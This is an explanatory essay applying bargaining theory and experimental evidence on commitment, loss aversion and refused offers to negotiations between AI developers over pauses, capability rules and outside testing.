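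A deadline can also end a standoff if neither side can move it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire in 1967. Deadlines the negotiators had set for themselves made little difference. A developer's planned release date looks more like a self-imposed deadline, since the developer can postpone it.

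A long future can also make agreement harder if the balance of power is shifting. Tingley studied bargaining in which one party expects to grow stronger and can't credibly promise not to use that strength later. The more the other party values the future, the more reason it has to choose a damaging conflict now. If B expects A's lead to grow, it may refuse a deal that A could reopen next year from a better position. To secure the deal, A would have to give up its right to renegotiate and lose the benefit of its later gains.

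### Demands that neither side can drop

Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. A union leader who would lose office for accepting less than a certain wage has good reason to reject a lower offer, and the employer knows it. A developer's chief executive could similarly promise staff and investors that the company will accept only a six-month stop. The tactic fails if the rival's chief executive has just made the same kind of promise about the capability rule.

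In 1982 the economist Crawford modelled negotiators who announce their demands before they know how costly it will be to back down. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), disagreement can occur in this model, and if backing down is unlikely to be costly, every equilibrium includes some risk of it. A simplified version with negotiators A and B shows how weak commitments make that risk unavoidable.

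Without announcements, A and B would settle on 60 and 40. Each can announce that it will accept only its favourite of the two deals. One announcement in four turns out to be irrevocable, and the developer can withdraw the others freely. Both developers then see whose announcement is irrevocable. If only one developer is bound, it gets its favourite deal, but if both are bound, the talks fail.

If A expects B to make an announcement and makes one too, there is a 3 in 16 chance that only A will be stuck, which gains A 10. There is a 1 in 16 chance that both will be stuck, which leaves A 20 worse off than if it had given in. On average, A therefore does better by making an announcement than by staying silent, and so does B, which faces the same odds. But when both make announcements, the talks collapse one time in 16, and each developer ends up with about 2 less on average than if both had kept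 quiet. If more than one announcement in three were irrevocable, a developer that expected its rival to make one would do better to stay silent.

Very weak commitments do little damage. In the example, if only one announcement in 20 were irrevocable, both sides would still make announcements, but the talks would collapse only once in 400 times. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows more generally that as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches a version of Nash's solution that allows for unequal bargaining power. Public statements by AI companies are therefore most dangerous when something else, such as a contract or a board vote, makes them hard to take back.

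DiGiovanni's 2026 model of bargaining between AI systems adds a stage before the talks, in which each agent decides what to commit to, when to commit, and how much to find out first about the other's commitments. An agent may even block a source of information so that the other can't influence it by committing first. Companies can do much the same. A negotiator may avoid hearing a rival's final position until their own board has approved one, or a company may send a lawyer who has no authority to accept less than its position.

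Other parts of the model are harder to apply to AI developers. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. But companies can rarely prove that they will keep a commitment, and outsiders can't inspect a board's intentions as one program might inspect another's code. The model also covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation. A developer that deals with many rivals may stand firm in one negotiation to avoid looking weak in the next, which would make a clash harder to resolve.

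Talks can also fail because of timing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers developers that want their AI systems to be compatible but prefer different ways of achieving this. If one developer is clearly ahead and commits first, the other does best to follow. In a close race, each may commit before it sees the other's choice, and they may end up with incompatible systems. The two could avoid this by agreeing on who commits first, but the first to commit would have the advantage, so they would have to bargain over the order.

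The same article suggests that developers may settle more easily than advanced AI systems would, because developers know less about who would gain from each arrangement. If A and B can't tell which of them will reach a given capability level first, neither has much reason to fight over the capability rule. This uncertainty makes early agreement easier, but it may also lead them to miss deals that would have been better for both.

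Another remedy is for each side to attach a fallback to its demand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. One time slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own side's favourite, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Suppose each assistant is also instructed to take the third slot if the demands are incompatible and the other assistant has the same instruction. Both people then get 1, and neither side had to soften its original demand.

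Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that each will be willing to accept a fallback that gives everyone at least their worst payoff from any efficient deal. If A and B have only the six-month stop and the capability rule on the table, A's worst payoff is 50 and B's is 30. A fallback with those payoffs, perhaps a shorter stop, would be much better for both than the 30 and 10 they get if the talks fail. Adding full disclosure to the list lowers A's guaranteed payoff to 35. If they could agree on any split that leaves neither worse off than no deal, the guarantee would fall to 30 and 10, the same as if the talks failed. The fallback therefore helps most when the parties have already narrowed the list.

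The proof also assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that no one punishes a party for being willing to renegotiate. Companies would have to write the fallback into a signed document before they announced their demands. They might then announce more often, because they would lose less in a clash. With a fallback of 50 and 30, A and B no longer lose anything when both are stuck, so each gains by announcing even when most announcements are irrevocable. If nearly all announcements were irrevocable, the two would end up at the fallback nearly every time, with 80 between them instead of 100.

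## How does loss aversion change what a developer will accept?

The bargaining models described so far treat a payoff of 35 as worth 35 to A, whatever A had before or expected. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky challenged this assumption in 1979 with *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains (loss aversion). A loss-averse developer may settle for different terms from those in Nash's formula, and in most models it settles for worse ones.

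### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky defined loss aversion using coin tosses. If heads wins the stake and tails loses it, a loss-averse person would rather play for 10 than for 100. Researchers usually express the strength of loss aversion as a coefficient, roughly the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*). A coefficient of 1 means no loss aversion. Someone with a coefficient of 2 turns down a coin toss that could win 15 or lose 10, because losing 10 weighs as much as gaining 20.

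In prospect theory, each further unit of loss also matters slightly less than the one before, which can make a party gamble to avoid a loss. Suppose A expects 50, and its no-deal payoff of 30 is really an average: it gets 50 if it wins the race and 10 if it loses, with equal probability. In the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a loss of *x* has a value of −2.25 × *x*^0.88. A deal worth 31 is a certain loss of 19, which has a value of about −30. Racing on has a value of about −29, because A has an even chance of losing nothing. A would therefore refuse 31, although that is more than it would get on average by racing. It would accept 32, so the effect is small here. (The calculation leaves out the theory's adjustments to probabilities.)

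### Why loss aversion weakens a bargainer

Most models of loss-averse bargaining keep the reference point and the extra weight on losses, but treat each unit of loss alike. Shalev (1997), in *Loss Aversion and Bargaining*, assumes that a party with reference point *r* values a payoff of *x* at

*x* if *x* is at least *r*, and *x* − λ(*r* − *x*) if *x* is below *r*.

In this formula λ is zero for a party that is not loss averse, so a λ of 1 corresponds to a coefficient of 2. Shalev then applies Nash's solution to these adjusted values. Let A have a λ of 1 and B a λ of 0. The outcome depends on A's reference point:

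| A's reference point | Value A puts on no deal | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or less | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 5 | 55 | 45 |
| 60 or more | 0 or less | 60 | 40 |

If A's reference point is 30 or less (top row), A would not count even a failure of the talks as a loss, so loss aversion makes no difference. If A's reference point is 40, no deal would leave A 10 points below it, and A counts that shortfall twice. A therefore bargains as if its no-deal payoff were 20 instead of 30, which moves 5 points from A to B. If A's reference point is 50, A bargains as if its no-deal payoff were 10, and the two developers split the 100 points equally.

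A's payoff stops falling at 50 because A would count anything lower as a loss. With a reference point of 50, the product of gains in Nash's formula is 1,600 if A gets 50. If A got 45, the product would be only 1,350, because the 5 below the reference point count double and A's gain would fall from 40 to 30. With a reference point of 55, A's payoff stops falling at 55 for the same reason.

If A expects 60 or more, it sees every deal that B might press it to accept as a loss. A then counts each point between 30 and 60 double, both when it compares a deal with no deal and when it compares one deal with another. This is the same as measuring A's payoff in a smaller unit, and under Nash's axiom on scale, a change of unit can't change the result. A therefore gets 60 again, although it will be disappointed if it expected 80.

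In Shalev's model, a loss-averse A that thinks it is owed 50 still accepts 35. That offer is a loss of 15, but no deal is a loss of 20, and A counts both double. Loss aversion also makes A more afraid of ending up with 30, which B can exploit. The model therefore can't explain why talks fail. Yet Shalev cites a 1985 experiment by Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale in which bargainers agreed less often when the experimenters described the outcomes as losses instead of gains. A may refuse if it sees continuing to race as a gamble, as in the example above, or if it doesn't think of no deal as a loss.

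### Expectations that the deal fulfils

Shalev then asked which reference points could last. If A expects 80 and gets 60, it will probably expect less next time. He calls an outcome *self-supporting* if parties that expect it then agree on it. In the example, A's self-supporting payoffs run from 50 to 60, so if A expects 57, it gets 57.

To narrow this range, Shalev assumes that a party can influence what the other side expects but can't fool itself. B can tell A that equal terms are normal in the industry, or act so confident that A lowers its hopes. Kahneman had suggested in 1992 that negotiators send some of their messages for this purpose. B does best if A expects 50. If A expected less, it would be less afraid of ending up without a deal, and if it expected more, it would resist sooner. Only a 50-50 split is both self-supporting and safe from this kind of manipulation.

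For a fixed total that the parties can divide freely, the general rule is

A's gain ÷ B's gain = (1 + λ_B) ÷ (1 + λ_A).

If A's loss aversion, λ, is 1 and B's is 0, A gains 20 of the surplus and B gains 40. If the two are equally loss averse, they return to the Nash split of 60 and 40. Loss aversion therefore hurts a developer only if its rival is less loss averse.

Shalev reached the same split by adding loss aversion to Rubinstein's alternating offers. Suppose each round of delay shrinks the surplus by 10 per cent. A counts each round's loss double, so it behaves as if the round shrank the surplus by 20 per cent. Loss aversion therefore acts like impatience, which reduces a party's share. In another version, the parties bargain repeatedly, and each one's reference point depends on its last payoff and any influence the other can exert. If that influence fades over time, expectations and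 deals converge on the same outcome.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which also takes each side's best case into account, predicts a smaller effect. Driesen, Perea and Peters (2009), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with loss aversion*, keep Shalev's formula and prove that this solution has exactly one self-supporting outcome, for any number of parties. For two parties, it satisfies

(1 + λ_A) × (B's best case − B's payoff) × (A's gain) = (1 + λ_B) × (A's best case − A's payoff) × (B's gain).

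In the example, A's best case is 90 and B's is 70. If A gains *g*, the equation becomes 2*g*² = (60 − *g*)². *g* is therefore about 24.9, so A gets 54.9 and B gets 45.1. Loss aversion reduces what A gets by about 5 under this solution and by 10 under Shalev's.

Both of these models rely on settled expectations. In *Alternating offers bargaining with loss aversion* (Driesen, Perea and Peters, 2012), a party's reference point is instead the best offer it has turned down, so the reference point changes during the talks. Under some further assumptions about how the parties play, the model has a single equilibrium, and loss aversion is again a disadvantage. A party's bargaining power falls with its own loss aversion and rises with its opponent's.

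### Which reference point would a developer use?

The predictions for A range from 50 to 60, depending on what it compares the deal with. A developer could plausibly use any of the following:

- Current practice. A compares the deal with carrying on as it does now, which is worth 30. Loss aversion has no effect, and A gets 60.
- A published policy. If A has announced that it will pause only on terms like the six-month stop, its reference point may be the 70 that this deal would give it. A also gets 60, but counts it as a loss of 10.
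- A rival's terms. If A thinks that it should get what B gets, its reference point is 50, and so is its payoff. If it has heard that a third developer got 55 from a similar deal, A gets 55.
- Expectations. A compares the deal with what it had good reason to expect. Past deals could support anything from 50 to 60, and 50 is the most likely if B can influence what A expects.

The leader, A, therefore loses the most if equal terms are seen as fair. An appeal to equality lowers A's payoff from 60 to 50 even if nobody's technology or earnings change. A public commitment to ambitious terms would protect A, but it raises the risk of a clash if B has made one too.

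A party might choose its own reference point. *Endogenous reference points in bargaining* (Karagözoğlu and Keskin, 2018) models two loss-averse parties that each choose a reference point, knowing that the talks may collapse. If the talks don't collapse, an arbitrator divides the resource by a rule that takes the reference points into account. A high reference point can therefore serve as a claim on the resource, but it makes a collapse more painful.

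Experiments give some support to the idea that using current practice as the reference point leaves the deal unchanged. Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, show that if loss-averse parties use their outside options as reference points, those options still affect the deal only if a party would really take them. Their laboratory data fit this prediction. If the parties instead compare the deal with what they put into the joint project, the model predicts that the larger contributor gets more. Contributions affected the outcome once the experimenters drew attention to them, though not quite as predicted. A developer that supplies most of the computing power for joint tests may therefore do better by talking about its contribution than about what it could earn elsewhere.

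There is also support for the theory, which the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006, that the reference point is what people expect. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, tested this theory in two experiments with 1,524 people. In one, 500 people chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50 per cent chance of earning 20 cents per line. Otherwise, they would receive either 20 dollars or nothing, regardless of how much they had transcribed. In one condition they had a 45 per cent chance of receiving the 20 dollars and a 5 per cent chance of receiving nothing, and in the other these odds were reversed.

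The odds of the fixed payment don't change what an extra line earns. If people compare their pay with what they had before the experiment, the odds shouldn't affect how much they work. If they compare it with what they expect, then when 20 dollars is likely, loss-averse people should work more and people who care more about gains than losses should work less. Loss-averse people should work more because low earnings would be more of a disappointment.

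Campos-Mercade and colleagues first measured each person's attitude to gains and losses. About three-quarters were loss averse and one-quarter were "gain-seeking", giving more weight to gains than to losses. The more loss averse people were, the more they responded to the change in expectations. Earlier tests of the theory may have disagreed because they averaged over people who should react in opposite ways under the theory. But in one of the two experiments, the gain-seeking group didn't reverse its behaviour as predicted. The size of the responses also differed from the theory's predictions, and the experimenters suggested that the status quo, attention and anchoring on a prominent number might matter as well.

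An AI developer's expectations are hard to observe, and its staff, board and investors may not share the same ones. Analysts can therefore easily adjust a prediction based on them after the event. It is more useful to look for events before the talks that would have changed the developer's expectations, such as a rival signing a similar contract.

These calculations also combine everything A cares about into one number. A may instead keep separate accounts for safety, revenue and secrecy, and count a loss in any of them. Suppose the six-month stop improves on current practice by 100 in safety but costs A 60 in revenue, for a net gain of 40. If A counts the lost revenue double, it sees a net loss of 20 and refuses. Loss aversion can then prevent a deal that would leave both sides better off, even when A's reference point is only current practice.

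### Why an existing agreement is hard to change

In *Loss Aversion and Inefficient Renegotiation*, Herweg and Schmidt (2013) use separate accounts of this kind to explain why parties stick to outdated contracts. A buyer and a seller agree on a service and a price, then learn that a different service would be better. They can renegotiate, but each compares the new terms with those of the old contract. The buyer feels a loss if it pays more, and the seller feels a loss if its costs rise. Each weighs its loss more heavily than an equal gain elsewhere in the deal.

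Suppose an evaluator pays a developer for ten days of access to a model and later wants twenty. The extra days would cost the developer 10. If λ is 1, each side counts its losses double, so the developer asks for 20 more and the evaluator counts that increase as 40. The evaluator therefore agrees only if the extra days are worth at least 40 to it. If they are worth 30, the contract stays as it is, although the change would have created a joint gain of 20.

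In general, the benefit to one side has to be at least (1 + λ)² times the harm to the other. The factor is squared because one side loses on the work and the other loses on the payment. If they differ in loss aversion, the factor is (1 + λ_A) × (1 + λ_B). A change that benefits one side and leaves the other no worse off can always go through, because the price can stay the same.

When the parties do change the contract, they usually change it too little. In Herweg and Schmidt's numerical example, the contract specifies a quantity of 1, and the best quantity turns out to be higher or lower. With a λ of 1, the parties keep the original quantity unless the best quantity exceeds 4 or falls below a quarter. If the best quantity rises to 8, they agree on only 2.

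A 2012 laboratory experiment by Bartling and Schmidt supports the theory. Some buyers and sellers renegotiated an existing contract, while others bargained in the same material situation without one. Prices responded less to new circumstances when there was a contract. Even when sellers with a contract asked for more money to cover a more expensive product, they asked for a smaller increase than sellers without one.

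Unlike a contract, a published safety policy can usually be revised by the developer alone, so the developer has to overcome only its own loss aversion. If a revision causes a loss in one account, it must bring a gain at least (1 + λ) times as large in another, or twice as large when λ is 1. The threshold is squared, to (1 + λ)², when someone else must consent, as when the developer has written the policy's testing terms into a contract with an evaluator, or when several developers have agreed on a common pause rule.

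Loss aversion makes such terms hard to strengthen as well as hard to weaken. If a joint rule promises ten days of outside testing, evaluators will see a cut to five days as a loss, and developers will see a rise to twenty as a loss too. The first number the parties write down may therefore last long after models have changed. A party that wants strict terms has reason to insist on them at the start rather than accept weak terms and hope to strengthen them later.

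But developers that foresee this will be more cautious about what they sign. Herweg and Schmidt show that parties are sometimes better off writing no long-term contract and negotiating when the need arises. This works best when each could easily find another partner on similar terms, so that neither feels much of a loss when the price is set. Few companies train frontier models, and a developer that wants its closest rivals to pause can't replace them with others. A long-term agreement is therefore more useful here than in a competitive market.

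Herweg and Schmidt also discuss indexation as a remedy, which ties the terms of a contract to something the parties can measure. A rule could set ten days of testing for one level of capability and twenty for the next. No one would have to ask for the increase, because the original agreement would already include it. The parties would still have to agree on how to measure capability.

A fixed review date might also help, but only under some theories of the reference point. Herweg and Schmidt assume that the parties compare any change with the existing terms, even if they expected it. If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, a change that everyone expected is less of a loss. A developer that announces from the start that it will rewrite its policy every year should then find it easier to do so. The announcement would also give rivals and evaluators less reason to rely on the current text.

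### How strong is the evidence for loss aversion?

The best-known estimate of loss aversion, a coefficient of 2.25, comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study of 25 graduate students, who made choices without real money at stake. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) comb
ines 607 estimates from 150 articles and puts the average at 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Its 2021 working paper gives a median of 1.69, which is lower than the average because a few very high estimates pull the average up. About 94 per cent of the estimates were above 1.

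A stricter analysis found much less loss aversion. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) used only published experiments that had available raw data and tested gambles mixing gains and losses. They fitted the same model to all of them and, as Brown and colleagues report, got an average loss aversion of 1.31 from 19 estimates. The narrow selection makes the estimates easier to compare but leaves out most of the research. A 2014 review of 109 estimates on consumers' choice of brands fell in between, at 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the statistical model.

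These differences affect the predictions. The middle column below gives A's payoff under Shalev's rule if A has the stated coefficient and B is not loss averse. The right-hand column applies Herweg and Schmidt's rule when both parties have that coefficient.

| Coefficient | A's payoff | Benefit needed per unit of cost to change a contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 60 | 1 |
| 1.31 (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart) | 56 | 1.7 |
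| 1.69 (median of 607 estimates) | 52 | 2.9 |
| 1.955 (average in the 2024 meta-analysis) | 50 | 3.8 |
| 2.25 (Tversky and Kahneman) | 48 | 5.1 |

At the lowest estimate of loss aversion above 1, A loses only 4 points, while the threshold for changing a contract rises faster because it depends on both parties' loss aversion. If loss aversion affects AI developers at all, it is therefore more likely to keep them from updating agreements than to change how they first divide a surplus.

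Some critics doubt that the coefficient measures a stable trait. Walasek and Stewart showed in 2015 that changing the range of gains and losses in a set of coin tosses could make loss aversion disappear or even reverse. They defended the finding in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, and argued that such estimates do not reliably measure loss aversion. If they are right, the weight of a concession may depend on what else is on the agenda. A month's delay could look small after a discussion of a year-long pause, but large after a discussion of sharing incident reports.

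David Gal and Derek Rucker go further and deny that losses generally have more impact than gains. Their critique, which Collins summarises in *The case against loss aversion*, offers inertia as another explanation for why people prefer the status quo. People may keep what they have because they see no strong reason to change. Inertia could explain why parties leave a contract alone, but it fits Bartling and Schmidt's experiment less well, because an existing contract also reduced the price increases that sellers chose to ask for. Anchoring on the old price could explain those smaller increases without loss aversion. A developer that wants to revise a joint rule faces much the same difficulty in each case, but the remedy differs. A fixed date for reconsidering the rule might be enough to overcome inertia, whereas a loss-averse party would also want compensation.

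It is less clear whether companies behave like the people in these studies. Participants in the research Brown and colleagues reviewed included students, farmers, children and members of the general public. They mostly decided for themselves, while executives, lawyers and a board review a developer's position. Discussion among them might correct one person's exaggerated fear of a loss. It might also increase that fear if each department defends its own budget or secrets, or if a negotiator expects more blame for a visible concession than credit for a safer industry.

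The people who run AI companies may also be gain-seeking, meaning that they give gains more weight than losses. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite research by Chapman, Snowberg and others that found up to 59 per cent of the general population to be gain-seeking, compared with about a quarter of students in laboratory samples. Attitudes to gains and losses are fairly stable over time, and gain-seeking fits behaviour such as speculative investment, so someone who has staked a career and billions of dollars on frontier AI could well be gain-seeking. In Shalev's formula, gain-seeking has the opposite effect to loss aversion. If A gives losses half the weight of gains and has a reference point of 50, A fears failing to reach a deal less than a neutral party would, and gets 65 instead of 60.

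## Does a failed deal raise or lower the next demands?

Developers that fail to agree can try again later. By then, each has turned down offers and knows more about what the other will accept. In some bargaining models, each side then demands at least as much as it has already refused, which makes a later deal harder to reach. But one side can also learn from the failure that it asked for too much, or be hurt enough to settle for less.

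### When a refused offer becomes a minimum

Suppose A demanded 65 of the 100, leaving 35 for B, while B demanded 45, leaving 55 for A, and the talks failed. When they resume a year later, the deal is worth only 85, perhaps because a third developer has caught up and a pause by A and B alone would do less good. The no-deal payoffs are still 30 for A and 10 for B, so Nash's formula gives A 52.5 and B 32.5.

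A's board may ask why it should take less than the 55 it turned down, and B's board may ask the same about 35. If both companies treat what they refused as a minimum, their demands total 90, but the deal is worth only 85. Because each insists on another 2.5, they end up with 30 and 10, a combined 45 less than the deal was worth.

*Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment* (Fershtman and Seidmann, 1993) models talks with a deadline, in which a party that rejects an offer can't later accept a poorer one. If the parties are patient enough, they put off agreement until the deadline.

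A simplified version with two rounds shows why. Assume that both sides get nothing without a deal, and that a coin toss decides who makes the offer in each round. In the last round, whoever makes the offer gives the other side only its minimum. If A offers B an amount *x* in the first round and B refuses, B will therefore get either *x* or the whole 100 in the last round, with equal odds. B loses nothing by refusing except time. If 100 in the last round is worth 95 in the first, B accepts only if

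*x* ≥ 0.95 × (100 + *x*) / 2,

which means an offer of at least 90.5. A would keep less than 10. It does better to offer nothing and wait for the second coin toss, which is worth 47.5 to it on average.

The delay depends on both sides being sure the last round will take place. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina describe negotiators who know a government could impose a deadline at any time. If A and B saw a one-in-four chance of the talks ending after the first round, B would accept about 55 at once, and A would rather offer that than wait. A threat of government action can therefore speed up a deal even if nobody knows when it will come.

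*Bargaining with history-dependent preferences* (Li, 2007) removes the deadline. The parties take turns making offers for as long as they like, and each prefers no deal to an agreement worth less to it than an offer it has refused. An agreement is worth less the later it comes, so the minimum each party will accept rises over time. If 100 next year is worth 90 now, A needs 61 a year after refusing 55, and B needs 39 a year after refusing 35. These add up to 100, so A and B would have nothing left to bargain over even if the deal had kept its full value. Li's parties foresee this and raise their offers only gradually. The more patient they are, the longer they take to agree. However, they divide a fixed amount, which never falls unexpectedly as A and B's did from 100 to 85.

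The deal fails at 85 only if the minimums are strict. Li (2004) also describes a milder assumption, in which a party puts a lower value on a deal that is worse than one it refused. If A counted its shortfall of 2.5 double, as a loss-averse party might, a payoff of 52.5 would be worth 50 to A, which it would still much prefer to no deal.

A party's minimum may also fall over time. *Repeated bargaining with reference‐dependent preferences* (2011) keeps the strict rule that parties prefer no deal to anything below their reference points, but lets those points change between periods. If A and B each lowered their minimum by one point a month, they could agree on a split of the 85 after three months.

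The prediction of delay also assumes that a generous offer makes the other side want more. *History-dependent Reciprocity in Alternating Offer Bargaining* (2010) assumes instead that a generous offer makes the other side less demanding. In that case, the parties agree immediately. If they are very patient, the split is about 62 to 38 per cent in favour of whoever responds to the first offer. Theory alone can't show which assumption fits AI companies.

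### Concessions that the other side can keep

A concession can weaken the party that makes it even if nobody is stubborn. In Compte and Jehiel's *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (2004), either party can leave the talks at any time. Each concession increases what the other side would get by leaving, but leaving always wastes part of what a deal would be worth. They show that both parties then concede only gradually.

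For example, suppose that if the talks fail, a regulator will impose terms halfway between the last two offers, at a cost of 5 to each developer. A offers B 15 out of 100, and B demands 65. The midpoint gives B 40, so after costs a breakdown would leave B with 35 and A with 55. If A raised its offer to 35, a breakdown would instead leave each with 45, so A would have given up 10 without any concession from B. If A raised its offer by only 2, it would risk only 1. Each side therefore moves a little and waits for the other to do the same. Once both have moved by 20, a breakdown would again leave A with 55 and B with 35, but they are much closer to a deal.

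AI developers are likely to face this problem because many of their concessions consist of information. If A shows B how it tests for dangerous capabilities, B can keep using the method after the talks fail. Suppose this raises B's no-deal payoff from 10 to 20. In a second round over the full 100, Nash's formula would then give B 45 instead of 40. A and B could agree beforehand that all offers lapse if the talks fail, which would stop a regulator from using them as a starting point, but B would still know the method.

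Compte and Jehiel also apply their model to joint projects in which a party can stop early and use whatever the others have contributed. A shared collection of safety tests works this way, since half a collection is still useful. A developer that contributes all its tests at the start gives its rival less reason to contribute any. Developers that expect the talks to fail should therefore exchange tests in small batches.

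### Experiments on claims and contracts

The main experiments on how earlier terms affect later demands used claims that had become impossible to meet, or contracts that the parties had already signed. They did not have people fail to reach a deal and then negotiate again.

Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, recruited 90 first-year students in Vienna. Each pair played the heads of two departments in an imaginary company. The one who did better in a general-knowledge quiz earned a claim to a salary of 1,660 points, and the other to 830. A roll of the dice then usually cut the budget from 2,490 points to 2,050, worth about 15 euros. The pair had 15 minutes to divide the budget by exchanging proposals and messages over a computer network, and neither got anything if they failed to agree.

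The cut made the two bargaining positions identical, because neither person could enforce their claim. In earlier experiments without claims, nearly everyone had agreed on an equal split. Here only 11 per cent of agreements were equal. The quiz winners got 60.5 per cent on average, and the most common agreement gave them two-thirds, the same proportion as in the original claims. The losers largely accepted the unequal splits. When asked what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, they gave the winner 61.6 per cent on average, and the winners gave themselves 64.0 per cent.

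This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treated their old claims as strict minimums. Together, the two claims exceeded the budget by 440 points, so no pair could have agreed if both people had insisted on theirs. But 37 of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money reached a deal. The old claims mostly affected how people divided the money, rather than whether they agreed.

But conflicting ideas of a fair share did slow the talks. In about half of the pairs, the shares the two people considered fair added up to more than the whole budget. When these pairs reached a deal, it took them 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for the others. The pairs that failed had started with offers twice as far apart as those of the successful pairs. Their ideas of fairness also differed more, but with only seven failures, that could be chance.

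Before the quiz, Gächter and Riedl also asked 22 other pairs what would be fair. These answers didn't predict how people later bargained, although the winners' average share was similar, at 62.3 per cent. People may settle on a view of fairness only once they know what they would gain from it. A developer's statements about fair terms may therefore predict its demands poorly if it makes them before it knows whether it will lead.

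If A and B had drafted a six-month stop worth 70 to A and 30 to B before the deal's total value fell to 85, they might scale both shares down, to 59.5 and 25.5. A would then get 7 more than the 52.5 it gets under Nash's formula. An offer made by only one side probably has less influence than a joint draft. The quiz losers knew that the winners had earned their claims under rules announced to both sides, whereas B never accepted that A deserved more than 55.

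*Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) reports the experiment on price increases that supported Herweg and Schmidt's theory. Students in Munich traded an imaginary good, with the seller proposing a price for delivery on Wednesday. If the buyer accepted, they had a contract. In 60 per cent of cases, delivery on another day turned out to be worth 50 more to the buyer. The seller could then ask for a higher price to change the day. If the buyer refused, the original contract applied. A second group had no contract, only a starting price and fallback payoffs that matched the first group's.

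Sellers with a contract asked for 14.9 more on average, compared with 27.0 for sellers without one. One in five sellers with a contract asked for nothing extra, about twice the proportion among sellers without one. Buyers with a contract refused about 6 per cent of price increases of 25 or less, while buyers without one refused only one out of 77.

A contract reduced later demands less when the seller had signed it on poor terms. In another version of the experiment, sellers first competed for the contract, which drove the price down from about 64 to 25. They later asked for 35.6 more, apparently to make up for the low price. Bartling and Schmidt found that even these sellers asked for less than similar sellers without a contract. A developer that accepts poor terms under pressure may still reopen them at the first opportunity.

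In this experiment, the contract stayed in force if the second talks failed. Talks that collapse before anyone signs, as those between OpenAI and Anthropic over cross-testing reportedly did, leave no contract to fall back on. The result therefore applies more to revising an existing safety agreement than to restarting talks that never produced one.

A third experiment suggests that vague terms cause more resentment than low ones. In 2008, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed that a contract sets what each side feels entitled to, and that a disappointed party does what the contract requires but withholds goodwill. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested this idea with 328 students in Zurich in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011). Buyers offered either a fixed-price contract or one with a price range, from which they would choose later. Sellers competed for both kinds in an auction.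 Once the seller knew the price, it could deliver low quality, which a seller interested only in money would never do because it cost the seller 5 and the buyer 40.

| Type of contract | Average price | Normal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 41 | 94% |
| Price range with a maximum of 140 | 51 | 75% |
| Price range with a maximum of 95 | 47 | 81% |

These figures cover the cases in which the good was cheap to produce. Sellers with a price range (middle row) received more money than sellers with a fixed price, yet delivered low quality about four times as often. Lowering the maximum price to 95 improved quality even though it also reduced the average price, so these sellers had apparently hoped for a price nearer the top of the range. When chance rather than competition between sellers set the fixed price, the share of sellers delivering normal quality fell from 94 to 84 per cent.

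If failed talks leave behind a draft that allows "five to thirty days" of outside testing, each developer may return feeling entitled to the end of the range it prefers. A developer that doesn't get its preferred length might still accept a deal and grant the promised access, but answer the evaluator's questions slowly.

All three experiments used students who dealt with each other anonymously for small sums. Average earnings were about 12 euros in Vienna, 25 euros in Munich and 59 Swiss francs in Zurich. Larger stakes could make a company less willing to give up a good deal out of pride. Unlike the students, a company can also replace its negotiator with someone who has never refused an offer. But a chief executive who has rejected an offer in public has a reputation to protect, and the students were anonymous.

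### How failure can lead to a deal

A refusal gives the other side information. In the earlier example of evaluation access, a test of B's model is worth 70 to A, B's cost is either 20 or 60, and A's best single offer is 20. If B believes that this offer is final and refuses it, A learns that B's cost is 60. A could then offer 60 in a second round and gain 10, so the first failure would lead to a deal.

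However, B may refuse the 20 even if that is its true cost, because it hopes for 60 later. Suppose that 100 in the second round is worth 90 now, and that there is no third round. If B is sure that A will offer 60 after a refusal, it will accept no less than 56 in the first round, even if its cost is 20. A would then gain at most 11.5 on average, less than half of the 25 it expects from a final offer of 20. But A doesn't have to raise its offer. If B would refuse the first offer whatever its cost, A learns nothing from the refusal and does best to offer 20 again in the second round, which is worth 22.5 to A even after the delay. A therefore learns less from a breakdown when B expects another round, and A's next offer may be no better than its first.

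The breakdown may also change what each side gets without a deal. Suppose customers blame A for the failure, and its no-deal payoff falls from 30 to 20. In a second round over the full 100, Nash's formula gives A 55 instead of 60. If B's no-deal payoff also falls by 10, the split returns to 60 and 40. A breakdown therefore weakens a developer's demands only if it lowers that developer's no-deal payoff more than its rival's. Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments suggest the shift would be smaller than the formula predicts.

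A strict minimum can block even this effect. If A's no-deal payoff fell to 10, the formula would give A 50, but if A had refused 55 in the first round, it would still hold out for 55.

### What to look for in a second round

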